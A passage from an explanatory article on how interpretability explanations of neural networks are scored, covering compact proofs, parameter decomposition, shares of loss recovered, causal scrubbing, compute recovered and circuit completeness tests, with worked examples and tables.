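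The compressed size depends on the choice of code, even for a network that everyone agrees is clean. An embedding with 128 rows and 113 columns has 14,464 entries. If it contains exactly five waves, it has ten patterns (a sine and a cosine for each wave), which take 10 × (128 + 113) = 2,410 numbers. A code with sines and cosines built in needs only ten numbers per row and the five frequencies, or 1,285 in total, but only someone who already knows what the network has learned can choose that code. Shaw and colleagues prove that some codes are as good as any other up to a constant, but for a small network the constant could be larger than the rest of the description.

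Training may not find the shortest solution even when the objective rewards it. Shaw and colleagues built a transformer by hand for an algorithmic task and showed that their description-length objective favoured this simple solution. Standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find a similar one.

Networks can also use very different shares of their neurons to run the same algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, changing the learning rule produced networks that all used a periodic method for modular addition, but the number of important neurons ranged from a few to nearly all. Much the same explanation would fit each network, although those with more important neurons would probably compress less well.

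A network stored in a small file can still be hard to interpret. Li's binary transformers store most of their weights in one bit each, 1/32 of the space ordinary weights take before any further compression, but they were harder to interpret than an ordinary network.

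## How long the explanation has to be

Some researchers therefore measure the explanation instead of the weights. Length alone is not enough, because "It adds two numbers and keeps the remainder" is a very short account of the modular addition network but would be just as true of a lookup table. A useful measure also has to check that the explanation matches the network.

Compact proofs and parameter decomposition are both attempts to measure how long an explanation of a network has to be. A compact proof turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of the network's accuracy. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into simple parts and counts how many of them the network needs for each input.

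### From an explanation to a guarantee

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95% of all possible inputs". If the number of inputs is finite, running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the network, but it is very long. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least 0% requires no calculation. An explanation is valuable if it gives a bound close to the true accuracy with much less work than brute force.

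Each proof combines a theorem with a calculation. The theorem is that, for every network of a given architecture, the calculation on its weights never gives a number above the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues prove the theorem once, run the calculation on a particular network, and count the arithmetic operations to get the length of the proof. The calculation uses the explanation where there is one and the worst case for everything else. They call this worst-case treatment pessimal ablation, because it replaces the unexplained activity with the most harmful values instead of zero or an average.

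### Finding the largest of four numbers

The test case is Max-of-4, in which a network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 small transformers on it from different random starts. Each has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. On average, the networks get 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

Each network's attention head gives more weight to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 raises a number's attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the input 10, 20, 22, 23, the head gives 76% of its attention to 23, 22% to 22, 2% to 20 and almost none to 10. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention, so 23 gets the highest logit. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

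Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table gives five of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks and the other figures rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
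| Sub-cubic, with worst cases added separately | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |

The brute-force proof takes about 140 trillion operations. The cubic proof takes about 34 million, because attention computes a weighted average, which makes many inputs redundant. For the input 3, 17, 40, 25, the cubic proof checks simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers but only one other number, such as 3, 3, 40, 25 and 17, 17, 40, 25. If the network gets all the simpler inputs right, it must also get the original right. The simpler inputs contain at most three different numbers, so the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 64.

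The sub-cubic proof avoids checking all these triples. Numbers well below the largest one get very little attention, so the proof can group them and assume the worst case for the whole group. This doesn't work for numbers close to the largest, and in one network the proof doesn't cover about 6.9% of the inputs.

The proof loses more by adding up worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose two parts of a network depend on the same number. When it is small, one part adds 10 to a score and the other subtracts 10, and when it is large they swap. The total is always 0, but adding each part's worst value separately gives −20. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before they look for the worst case, which in this example gives exactly 0. The change raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

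Those two figures come from the same networks, with the same number of unexplained dimensions, so a low bound can reflect the skill of whoever wrote the proof as well as the quality of the explanation.

### Counting what remains unexplained

Unexplained dimensionality is the number of values someone would still have to look up to predict the network's behaviour, if the structure assumed in the proof is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof separates the network into its attention scores, its copying and a direct path from the last number to the output. This leaves three tables of 64 × 64 values and two of 64 × 4, a total of 12,800, which rounds to 2¹⁴.

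The cubic proof thus leaves more values unexplained than the network has weights. The measure treats each 64 × 64 table as arbitrary, although the network builds these tables from thinner matrices. Most of the reduction from 2³⁰ comes from the architecture, which the researchers knew before they looked at any weights. Most of the much smaller further reduction, from 2¹⁴ to 2¹³ or 2¹², comes from what they learned from the trained weights.

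Knowing the architecture still saves a lot of computation, especially on longer inputs. A brute-force proof for Max-of-20 would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy, and its unexplained dimensionality stays at about 2¹⁴.

Across the strategies, shorter proofs rely on more understanding of the network but give looser bounds. Going from brute force to the cubic proof cuts the work by a factor of 4 million and loosens the bound by less than 5 percentage points. Going from the cubic to the sub-cubic proof cuts the work by a further factor of 16 but loosens the bound by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues compare this to lossy compression. An explanation that simplifies the network more also departs from it more, unless the network is as simple as the explanation.

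Comparing networks under the same strategy separates the quality of an explanation from its length. Some strategies assume that a single direction determines the attention scores. This is nearly true in all the networks, since the strongest direction is on average about 620 times as strong as the next, but the assumption is more accurate in some than in others. The bounds were tighter where it was more accurate. In the clearest case, the ratio of the two strengths explained 41% of the variance in the bounds, a real but moderate effect.

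A compact proof therefore gives a length and a bound, but no rule for weighing one against the other. The cubic proof has a tighter bound than the sub-cubic proof but is longer, and neither is better overall. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which judges interpretability research by criteria from the philosophy of science, treats accuracy and simplicity as separate virtues of an explanation. It recommends using compact proofs to test both, whatever method produced the explanation.

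### Why small errors ruin the bound

The unexplained parts of these networks do little harm in practice. For example, attention scores depend slightly on the positions of the numbers, which should be irrelevant to the task. Setting this dependence to zero raises average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%. But a proof has to cover the worst way such small effects could combine. If 1,000 unrelated effects each change a score by 0.01 in a random direction, they typically add up to about 0.3, but in the worst case they add up to 10.

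The problem gets worse when matrices are multiplied together. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. To save work, Gross and colleagues keep the strongest directions of each matrix and try to bound the effect of the rest without multiplying them out. The next table gives several bounds on the largest error in one network. On the same scale, raising an input number by 1 changes its attention score by about 7, so the last column converts each bound into an equivalent change in the input number.

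| How to bound the error | Error | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the leftovers and check every entry | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the leftovers and use the strength of the strongest direction | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Find the strongest direction of each leftover and multiply the strengths | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply the norms of the four leftovers | 2,732 | 390 |

The real error is too small to make the head confuse two neighbouring numbers. But the numbers run only from 0 to 63, so a proof that allows for an error of 390 steps guarantees nothing. The four leftovers look like noise and mostly cancel, but the last method assumes they line up perfectly. A more careful method lowers the bound to 5.67 without multiplying all four matrices. A version whose compute grows only in proportion to the number of weights gives a bound of 97.

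Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise does not build up from layer to layer. If so, a network could run a simple algorithm with only harmless noise and still have no compact proof with a useful bound. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would bring the method closer to ordinary ablation.

### Proofs about other networks

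Researchers can also use compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same network. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu and colleagues studied networks that compose the elements of a group, a task that Chughtai and colleagues had analysed using irreducible representations. They found sets of vectors in the weights that form regular solids, such as a tetrahedron in networks that compose reorderings of four objects. They turned both their own explanation and an earlier one into proofs. A more complete explanation should give either a tighter bound or a shorter proof, so the comparison doesn't depend on which explanation a reader finds more natural.

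On such small tasks, though, a computer can establish accuracy almost immediately by checking every pair of inputs, so a short proof is useful only as a measure of the explanation. There are only 14,400 pairs of reorderings of five objects, and 12,769 pairs in addition modulo 113.

A pretrained language model has too many possible inputs to check by brute force. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues study, described below, has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and reads up to 512 of them, so the number of possible full-length inputs has about 2,400 digits. A proof also needs a precise definition of a right answer and of how likely each input is, which addition problems have and ordinary text lacks. Gross and colleagues leave open whether the method can scale, and think this depends mostly on whether researchers can get accurate explanations of large models. Their transformers also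 had no MLPs or normalisation layers, which language models have.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition searches for an explanation automatically, without a researcher having to supply one. It writes the weights as a sum of components and trains them so that each input needs only a few simple ones. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) base this approach on description length in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They argue that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but longer than necessary, because a mechanism can involve many neurons and share them with other mechanisms.

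The simplest component is a rank-one matrix, built from two lists of numbers. One list picks out a direction in the input and the other sets the direction of the output. If the lists are (1, 0, 3) and (2, 1), the input (4, 5, 1) gives 4 × 1 + 5 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 7, and the output is 7 × (2, 1) = (14, 7). The input (3, 8, −1) gives 0, so the output is (0, 0). A more complicated component is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number of them that add up to it.

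Suppose there are C components, and recording how strongly a rank-one piece acts takes α bits. The description length for an input x is then

L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank), summed over the components that x uses

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify a component, and the second is the number needed to record its activity. With 1,024 components and α = 8, an input that uses ten rank-one components takes 10 × (10 + 8) = 180 bits, compared with 8,192 bits to record the activity of every component.

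The same formula determines when two components should count as one. If two rank-one components act together, they take 36 bits separately but only 26 as one rank-two component, which needs only one name. If only one of them acts, it takes 18 bits on its own, while the merged component still takes 26. Merging therefore saves bits if they act together on more than 44% of the inputs that use either of them. With α = 40, the threshold is 80%. With α = 0, everything merges into a single component, the original network. Braun and colleagues describe α as setting the resolution of the decomposition, so the number of components partly reflects the researcher's choice of α.

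The formula also has a loophole, since it doesn't count the bits needed to write down the components. One could invent a component for each training input that gives the right output for that input alone, then add one more so that they all sum to the original weights. Every input would then need just one component, but the result would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. To rule this out, Braun and colleagues require that the output stay the same when the unused components are removed, wholly or partly and in any combination. The invented components fail this test because they interfere with each other when several are present.

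Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, approximates these requirements with three losses. The faithfulness loss makes the components add up to the original weights. For the minimality loss, the method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most for an input, runs the network with only those, and penalises differences from the original output. The simplicity loss penalises a smooth stand-in for rank, because rank itself changes in jumps and so doesn't provide the gradients that training needs.

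Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network computes 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x), with only 50 neurons, too few for each function to have its own. Starting from 130 components, the method found one for each of the 100 functions, although some components also contributed to a second function. When the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers, more components contributed to two functions. The method was also sensitive to its training settings, and each component took as much memory as the whole network, which made the method impractical for language models.

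### Ten thousand parts of a language model

A later method, stochastic parameter decomposition, saved memory by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) built on this method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* with adversarial parameter decomposition, which mainly adds the adversarial and frequency losses described below.

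Both methods replace gradient estimates with causal importance, a number between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent there should not affect the output, a value of 1 means that the network needs all of it, and a value of 0.3 means that the network should work with any amount of it from 30% to 100%. A second neural network learns to predict these values from the first network's activations. In the adversarial version, training minimises a weighted sum of five losses.

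| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in output when an optimiser picks the most harmful removals that the importance values allow |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in output when the allowed removals are random |
| Importance minimality | Using many subcomponents at each token |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that matter at many tokens |
| Leftover size | The difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents |

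The frequency loss is there because a single rank-one matrix can hold several unrelated mechanisms. In one theoretical construction, 64 small circuits share layers of 21 neurons, and the matrices for eight of them can sum to a matrix that still has rank one. Combining them doesn't raise the importance loss, because at most one circuit is active at a time.

The frequency loss multiplies a subcomponent's total importance by the logarithm of 1 plus that total. A subcomponent that matters fully at 1,000 tokens contributes 1,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 9,970. Two that each matter fully at 500 tokens contribute about 8,970 in total, so splitting the subcomponent lowers the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by description length, because errors in a frequently used subcomponent affect more outputs, so its numbers must be specified to more digits. They are not confident that this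 is the best choice.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still alive after training, meaning that their average importance was above one millionth. The model uses an average of 205 subcomponents at each token, or 2.1% of the live ones.

| Layer | Live subcomponents | In use per token |
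|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 |

Many of the subcomponents have recognisable roles. One in layer 1, for example, responds to some forms of the verb "to be", and combines with another to detect phrases such as "it is".

The decomposition gives a short description of the computation at each token, but not of the whole model. It covers 24 matrices with about 28 million weights and leaves out the embeddings, which hold most of the other 39 million. Each subcomponent consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so the live subcomponents together hold between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the matrices they describe. The 205 used at one token hold at most 0.8 million. A prediction also depends on earlier tokens, so explaining the last word of a 20-token sentence could involve about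 4,100 uses of subcomponents, with many subcomponents used more than once.

The published dimensions of the network that predicts causal importance imply that it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. None of the five losses counts these weights. A subcomponent can be described without this network, but the figure of 205 per token depends on its predictions. The description is also approximate, because the model predicts text less well when it runs on only the subcomponents marked as important.

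### Simple parts and simple computations

Counting parts makes sense only if the parts are about equally simple. The researchers knew how many mechanisms to expect in the 100-function network, but there is no such number for a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues write that "we lack a principled, general-purpose measure of the computational simplicity" of a subcomponent, and call developing one an open problem. They use rank and frequency as stand-ins, and think these may fail in ways they haven't yet found.

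They also point out that a short list of the weights in use is not a short description of the computation. Their diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent affects another on a given input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. For the modular addition network, the equivalent would be a list of the sine and cosine directions for the five key frequencies, without the trigonometric identities that turn them into a sum.

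## The share of the loss that a circuit explains

An explanation, however short, also has to fit the network. To test the fit, researchers usually keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and compare the loss with that of the full network. Many report the result as a share:

share explained = (baseline loss − circuit loss) / (baseline loss − full loss)

The baseline is the loss expected from an explanation that gets nothing right. A circuit that matches the baseline scores 0%, and one that matches the full network scores 100%.

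The choice of baseline can change the score a lot. Suppose the full network has a loss of 1 and the circuit has a loss of 1.6. With a baseline loss of 2, the share is 0.4/1 = 40%. With a baseline loss of 4, it is 2.4/3 = 80%, and with 10, 8.4/9 = 93%. The circuit's loss is 0.6 higher than the network's in every case, but the formula divides that gap by a larger number as the baseline loss rises, so any imperfect circuit scores higher against a worse baseline.

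### Restricted and excluded loss

For the modular addition network, Nanda and colleagues used raw losses instead of shares. For each candidate answer, the network's logits form a 113 × 113 table with one entry for each pair of inputs *a* and *b*. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of 12,769 components, most of them a wave in *a* multiplied by a wave in *b*.

The restricted loss is the loss after setting everything to zero except the constant and the 20 components that make up the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. The excluded loss is computed on the training pairs only, after removing just the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect them, but the Fourier algorithm can't work without its key frequencies.

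The two losses show the network shifting from one solution to the other. During memorisation, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss, while the restricted loss stays high. During circuit formation, the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall. During cleanup, the excluded loss levels off and the restricted loss keeps falling.

A share would be hard to interpret during this handover. A network that has only memorised its training pairs can assign high probability to wrong answers on the other pairs, so its test loss can be higher than that of an even guess. Suppose the full network has a test loss of 10 and the key frequencies alone give 4. An even guess has a loss of ln 113, or 4.73, so the share is (4.73 − 4)/(4.73 − 10) = −14%, even though the circuit has a lower loss than both the guess and the full network.

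### Shares above 100%

Once training had finished, Nanda and colleagues simplified the network in several ways and measured the loss each time.

| What remains | Loss |
|---|---|
| The full network | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The full network, with formulas in place of 433 neurons | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the ten key directions in the MLP's output | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
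| Only the waves in a + b in each neuron | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A weighted sum of five cosines in place of the logits | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Everything except the ten key directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than an even guess, so its share is −11%. Keeping only the key frequencies lowers the loss by 70%, but the circuit's share is only 100.0000036% because it is measured against the much larger loss of an even guess. A circuit with a loss of 0.0001, about 400 times that of the full network, would still score 99.998%. For a network this accurate, the ratio of the circuit's loss to the full network's is much more informative than the share.

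Removing parts of a network can lower the loss because noise in the logits raises cross-entropy on average. When the right answer is far ahead, the loss is roughly the sum of e^(−gap) over the wrong answers, where the gap is the right answer's lead in logits. If noise raises a gap by 1 half the time and lowers it by 1 the other half, the average of e^(−gap) grows by a factor of 1.54, because the smaller gap adds more loss than the larger gap removes. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the factor is e^(σ²/2). Noise of about 1.55 logits, which is small next to a typical gap of about 20, would therefore be enough to explain why the full network's loss is 3.3 times that of its key frequencies.

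A share above 100% therefore means that the omitted parts raise the loss on average over the inputs tested. In this network they are probably noise, some of it perhaps left over from memorisation. The five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the logits. The other 5% makes the predictions worse, so it is not evidence of a missing mechanism.

### Causal scrubbing

Removing frequencies shows which signals a network needs, but it doesn't test claims about what each part computes. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, gives a way to test such claims together. The method replaces activations with those from other inputs whenever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

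Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. The explanation also says that part C and the third number are irrelevant. One round of the test works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). Its correct answer is "yes".
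2. For D, pick a random input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, pick an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 2, 9). For B, pick one that agrees on the second number, such as (1, 3, 6).
4. For everything the explanation calls irrelevant, use random inputs. This includes the second and third numbers that reach A.
5. Run the network with this mixture of activations and compute the loss on the reference answer.

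The researchers repeat this many times and average the losses. If the explanation is right, the average should equal the network's normal loss. They then convert the average to a "percentage of loss recovered" using the general formula. For the baseline, they usually shuffle the correct answers randomly among the inputs.

An explanation can reach 100% without being useful. The claim "the whole network computes the answer" allows swaps only between inputs with the same answer, so the loss can't change. More specific explanations allow more swaps, which gives them more chances to fail. A percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how specific the explanation was.

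### Brackets and a constant guess

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The network is right 99.99% of the time, with a loss of 0.0003. The researchers claimed that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and that a third head checks that every opening bracket is closed later in the string. They then added claims about how the heads get this information.

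The table compares two baselines. Shuffling the answers gives a loss of 4.30. Always giving "balanced" a probability of 26%, the share of strings that are balanced, gives a loss of only 0.573.

| Claims tested | Loss | Share, shuffled answers | Share, constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the three heads check | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| Also how the first two heads do it | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| Also how the third head does it | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
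| All of these | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

The explanation with all the claims recovers 72% of the loss by Redwood's measure, yet its predictions have a higher loss than a constant guess that ignores the input. One of the developers pointed this out in a comment and said that the post should have included the constant guess, but that the explanation was still meaningful. The scrubbed network keeps the original's confidence, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss. The developer expected that rescaling its confidence would make it much better than a constant guess, but did not report testing this. A critic replied that the developers shouldn't expect anyone else to care about such a result without a very thorough justification.

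The accuracy figures partly support the developer's view. The scrubbed network is right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time. The scrubbed network therefore does carry information about the brackets, although much less than one would expect from the 72% figure.

A fairly high score can also hide a mistake. In an earlier version, the researchers left out the check for an opening bracket and still recovered 88%. Adding the check raised the score to 93%.

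### Induction in a small language model

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the team's second test, which studied induction heads in a two-layer language model without MLPs. These heads continue repeated text. For example, after "Mr. Dursley" has appeared, an induction head helps the model complete "Mrs. Durs" with "ley". In the standard explanation, a first-layer head records at each token which token came before it. The induction head then finds the token that followed the earlier "urs" and copies it.

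This test used a much stricter baseline. The researchers replaced only the induction heads' outputs with those from unrelated text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 increase.

| Information the induction heads can use | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Only what the standard explanation allows | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
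| Also the last three tokens, for deciding where to look | 76% |
| Also the actual attention patterns of four first-layer heads | 91% |
| As in the third row, but with three heads treated as looking only at the current token | 86% |

The standard explanation leaves a loss of about 0.194, which gives it a score of 35%. It would have scored 99.7% if the baseline had been an even guess over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The stricter baseline is better here because the explanation covers only the induction heads, and a score measured against an even guess would also have included the effect of everything else the model has learned.

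The researchers preferred the last version to the one that scored 91%. The last version recovers less of the loss but describes more specifically what the three heads do. The researchers had no formula for this trade-off and relied on judgement.

### What a high percentage can miss

Because the measure uses average loss, opposite errors can cancel. If a network has a loss of 0.2 on each of two inputs and the scrubbed version has losses of 0.1 and 0.3, the averages match and the share is 100%. Comparing the losses one input at a time would reveal the difference, but it would also require an explanation to reproduce the network's random errors, which the measure's developers did not want.

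Redwood Research describes another way for a wrong explanation to score well. A network may have one circuit that applies a rule of thumb and a second that suppresses the first where the rule fails. If the rule works on every test input, the suppressing circuit only raises the loss. Leaving that circuit out of the explanation improves the score, and can push it above 100%, although the network needs it for other inputs. This is less of a concern for modular addition, where researchers can test every pair of inputs.

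Independent swaps can also reduce noise that is present in the real network. Suppose two parts each add 1 to a logit or subtract 1 from it, and always match. Their sum is 2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If the test draws the two parts from different inputs, the variance falls to 2 and the loss may fall too. The explanation then looks better because it leaves out a real connection between the parts.

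Redwood suggests letting an adversary add detail to an explanation wherever this changes the result most. An explanation that leaves out something important would then be more likely to fail.

### The developers' doubts

A few months after publication, one of the developers wrote about the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The developer would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but couldn't tell whether explanations with lower scores were mostly right or nearly useless. The developer proposed judging an explanation by what people can do with it, such as finding inputs that fool the network.

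In a later review, co-author Buck Shlegeris still defended the measure as the most reasonable one available. He thought its main contribution had been negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. In his view, nobody has explained a non-toy network very faithfully, so measuring faithfulness no longer matters much.

One person who replied agreed with most of this but pointed to later uses of the method. They had applied a version of causal scrubbing to the explanation of the modular addition network and found that the explanation held up quite well. The reply includes no figures, so it is only weak evidence that the explanation of this toy network passes a test that explanations of language models tend to fail. Thomas Kwa asked whether Shlegeris's pessimism also covered circuits that list the important parts without saying what each one does. Another commenter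 thought Shlegeris meant explanations that people can fully understand, and had no strong opinion about circuits whose parts are unlabelled.

### Measuring the shortfall in training compute

For language models, giving every token equal probability is such a poor baseline that almost any circuit explains a high share of the loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposes converting the loss into training compute instead. The measure, now called pretraining compute recovered, is the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss, as a percentage of the compute used to train the original model.

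"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports two measures of how well a sparse autoencoder reproduces GPT-4's activations. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, which in this case had 16 million items. Replacing the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's output recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against a baseline that set those activations to zero. But the resulting loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The researchers preferred the compute figure because zeroing a whole layer's activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

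In a newer example, Bushnaq and colleagues decompose a small language model into subcomponents. They use a slightly different definition, based on when the model first reached the same loss during its own training. Guessing evenly over the model's 50,277 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,277, or 10.83, which is the baseline for the third column.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Share, even guess | Compute recovered |
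|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover weights | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents after random removals | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 96.5% | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

With random removals, for example, the share is (10.83 − 2.84)/(10.83 − 2.71) = 98.4%. That makes the decomposition look nearly perfect, but it predicts text only as well as the original model did about a quarter of the way through training.

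The short description in the fourth row uses an average of 205 subcomponents per token and recovers less than 12% of the compute. Random removals do better because they usually leave part of each supposedly unimportant subcomponent in place. Together, these subcomponents must therefore contribute something to the predictions.

### Why the last hundredths matter

The table also shows how unevenly a language model's loss falls. The first 8% of training brought it from about 10.83 to 3.02, and the remaining 92% lowered it by another 0.31. A model can quickly learn the most common patterns, such as which words are frequent and which often follow each other. These patterns affect almost every token, so learning them accounts for most of the fall. Much of what the model learns later affects few tokens and barely changes the average loss.

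In the earlier compression example, reducing a model to guessing on addition problems raised the average loss by only 0.0007. The shortfall of 0.13 under random removals is large enough to hide the failure of more than 180 such skills.

The same shortfall could also come from the model getting slightly worse on all text. If the probability of every correct token fell by 12%, the average loss would again rise by 0.13, and the model might keep all its skills in weaker form. Neither the share nor the compute figure shows which case occurred, so a researcher would have to compare losses separately for different kinds of text.

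Compute recovered also depends on the shape of the training curve, so it should not be read as the percentage of a model's abilities that an explanation covers. Late in Bushnaq's training run, a difference of 0.01 in loss corresponds to almost 18% of the compute, so small measurement errors matter. In the modular addition network, nearly all of the fall in test loss happened between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 of 40,000. Most circuits that did better than guessing but worse than the finished network would therefore recover between 24% and 35% of the compute, whether they were poor or quite good. A circuit that beat the finished network would have no score.

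Comparisons between models are also uncertain. Bushnaq and colleagues say their results compare well with the 10% for GPT-4, since they decomposed almost a whole model and Gao and colleagues replaced one layer, but they warn that this comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. The two groups also define the percentage differently. A new model designed for a small budget may reach a given loss with less compute than a large model had used when it reached that loss during training, which would make the percentage lower under Gao's definition.

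### Scores for attribution graphs

Few papers still report compute recovered, and some newer work reports scores that don't use the loss. *Circuit Tracing*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, replaces a language model's MLPs with a more readable approximation called a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder computes a small number of active features, each of which can contribute to several later layers. For a given prompt, researchers draw an attribution graph of how the features influence each other and the output. Error nodes in the graph represent what the transcoder fails to reproduce.

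*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores for such graphs. The replacement score is the fraction of paths from the input tokens to the output that pass only through features. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or input tokens instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output.

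The replacement score is usually lower because a single error node disqualifies the whole path. If 95% of the input at each step is free of errors, a four-step path has a 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% chance of avoiding them all. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports similar results for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8.

The number of steps can therefore change the replacement score even if each step is equally well explained. In one comparison, switching from transcoders that write to a single layer to cross-layer ones raised the score from 0.37 to 0.61, while the average path shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3. By a rough estimate, the error-free fraction per step rose only from 76% to 81%, so most of the improvement came from shorter paths.

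The scores also depend on the prompts. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both scores rose as conversations went from two turns to six, although the features stayed the same. More accurate reconstruction does not always give better scores, either. The design with the best scores had a slightly larger error on individual tokens than one of the other designs (0.167 against 0.162).

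The graph includes the error nodes, so it reproduces the model's output on the prompt however much those nodes contribute. A replacement score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the features preserve 80% of the model's performance. To find out how well the features predict text on their own, one would have to remove the errors and measure the loss.

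## Whether a circuit is complete: tests by ablation

A circuit can match a network's performance and still leave out parts the network uses. This happens when the network has more than one way to get the right answer, because a circuit needs only one of them to score well. Researchers therefore also remove some of the circuit's parts from both the circuit and the full network, and check whether the two respond alike.

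### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced these tests in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, the right answer is the indirect object, Mary. They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 over their test sentences, which corresponds to giving the right name about 35 times the probability of the other.

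Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that John occurs twice, others steer attention away from John, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. These averages contain no information about which name is repeated, but they still indicate that the sentence calls for a name. The researchers left the MLPs intact.

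Wang and colleagues set three criteria. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, F(C) that of the circuit C, and C∖K the circuit without a set of heads K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in C.
- Minimality: for every head v in C, there is a set K of other heads in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

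The circuit is fairly faithful. Its logit difference is 0.46 below the model's, so it keeps 87% of the performance.

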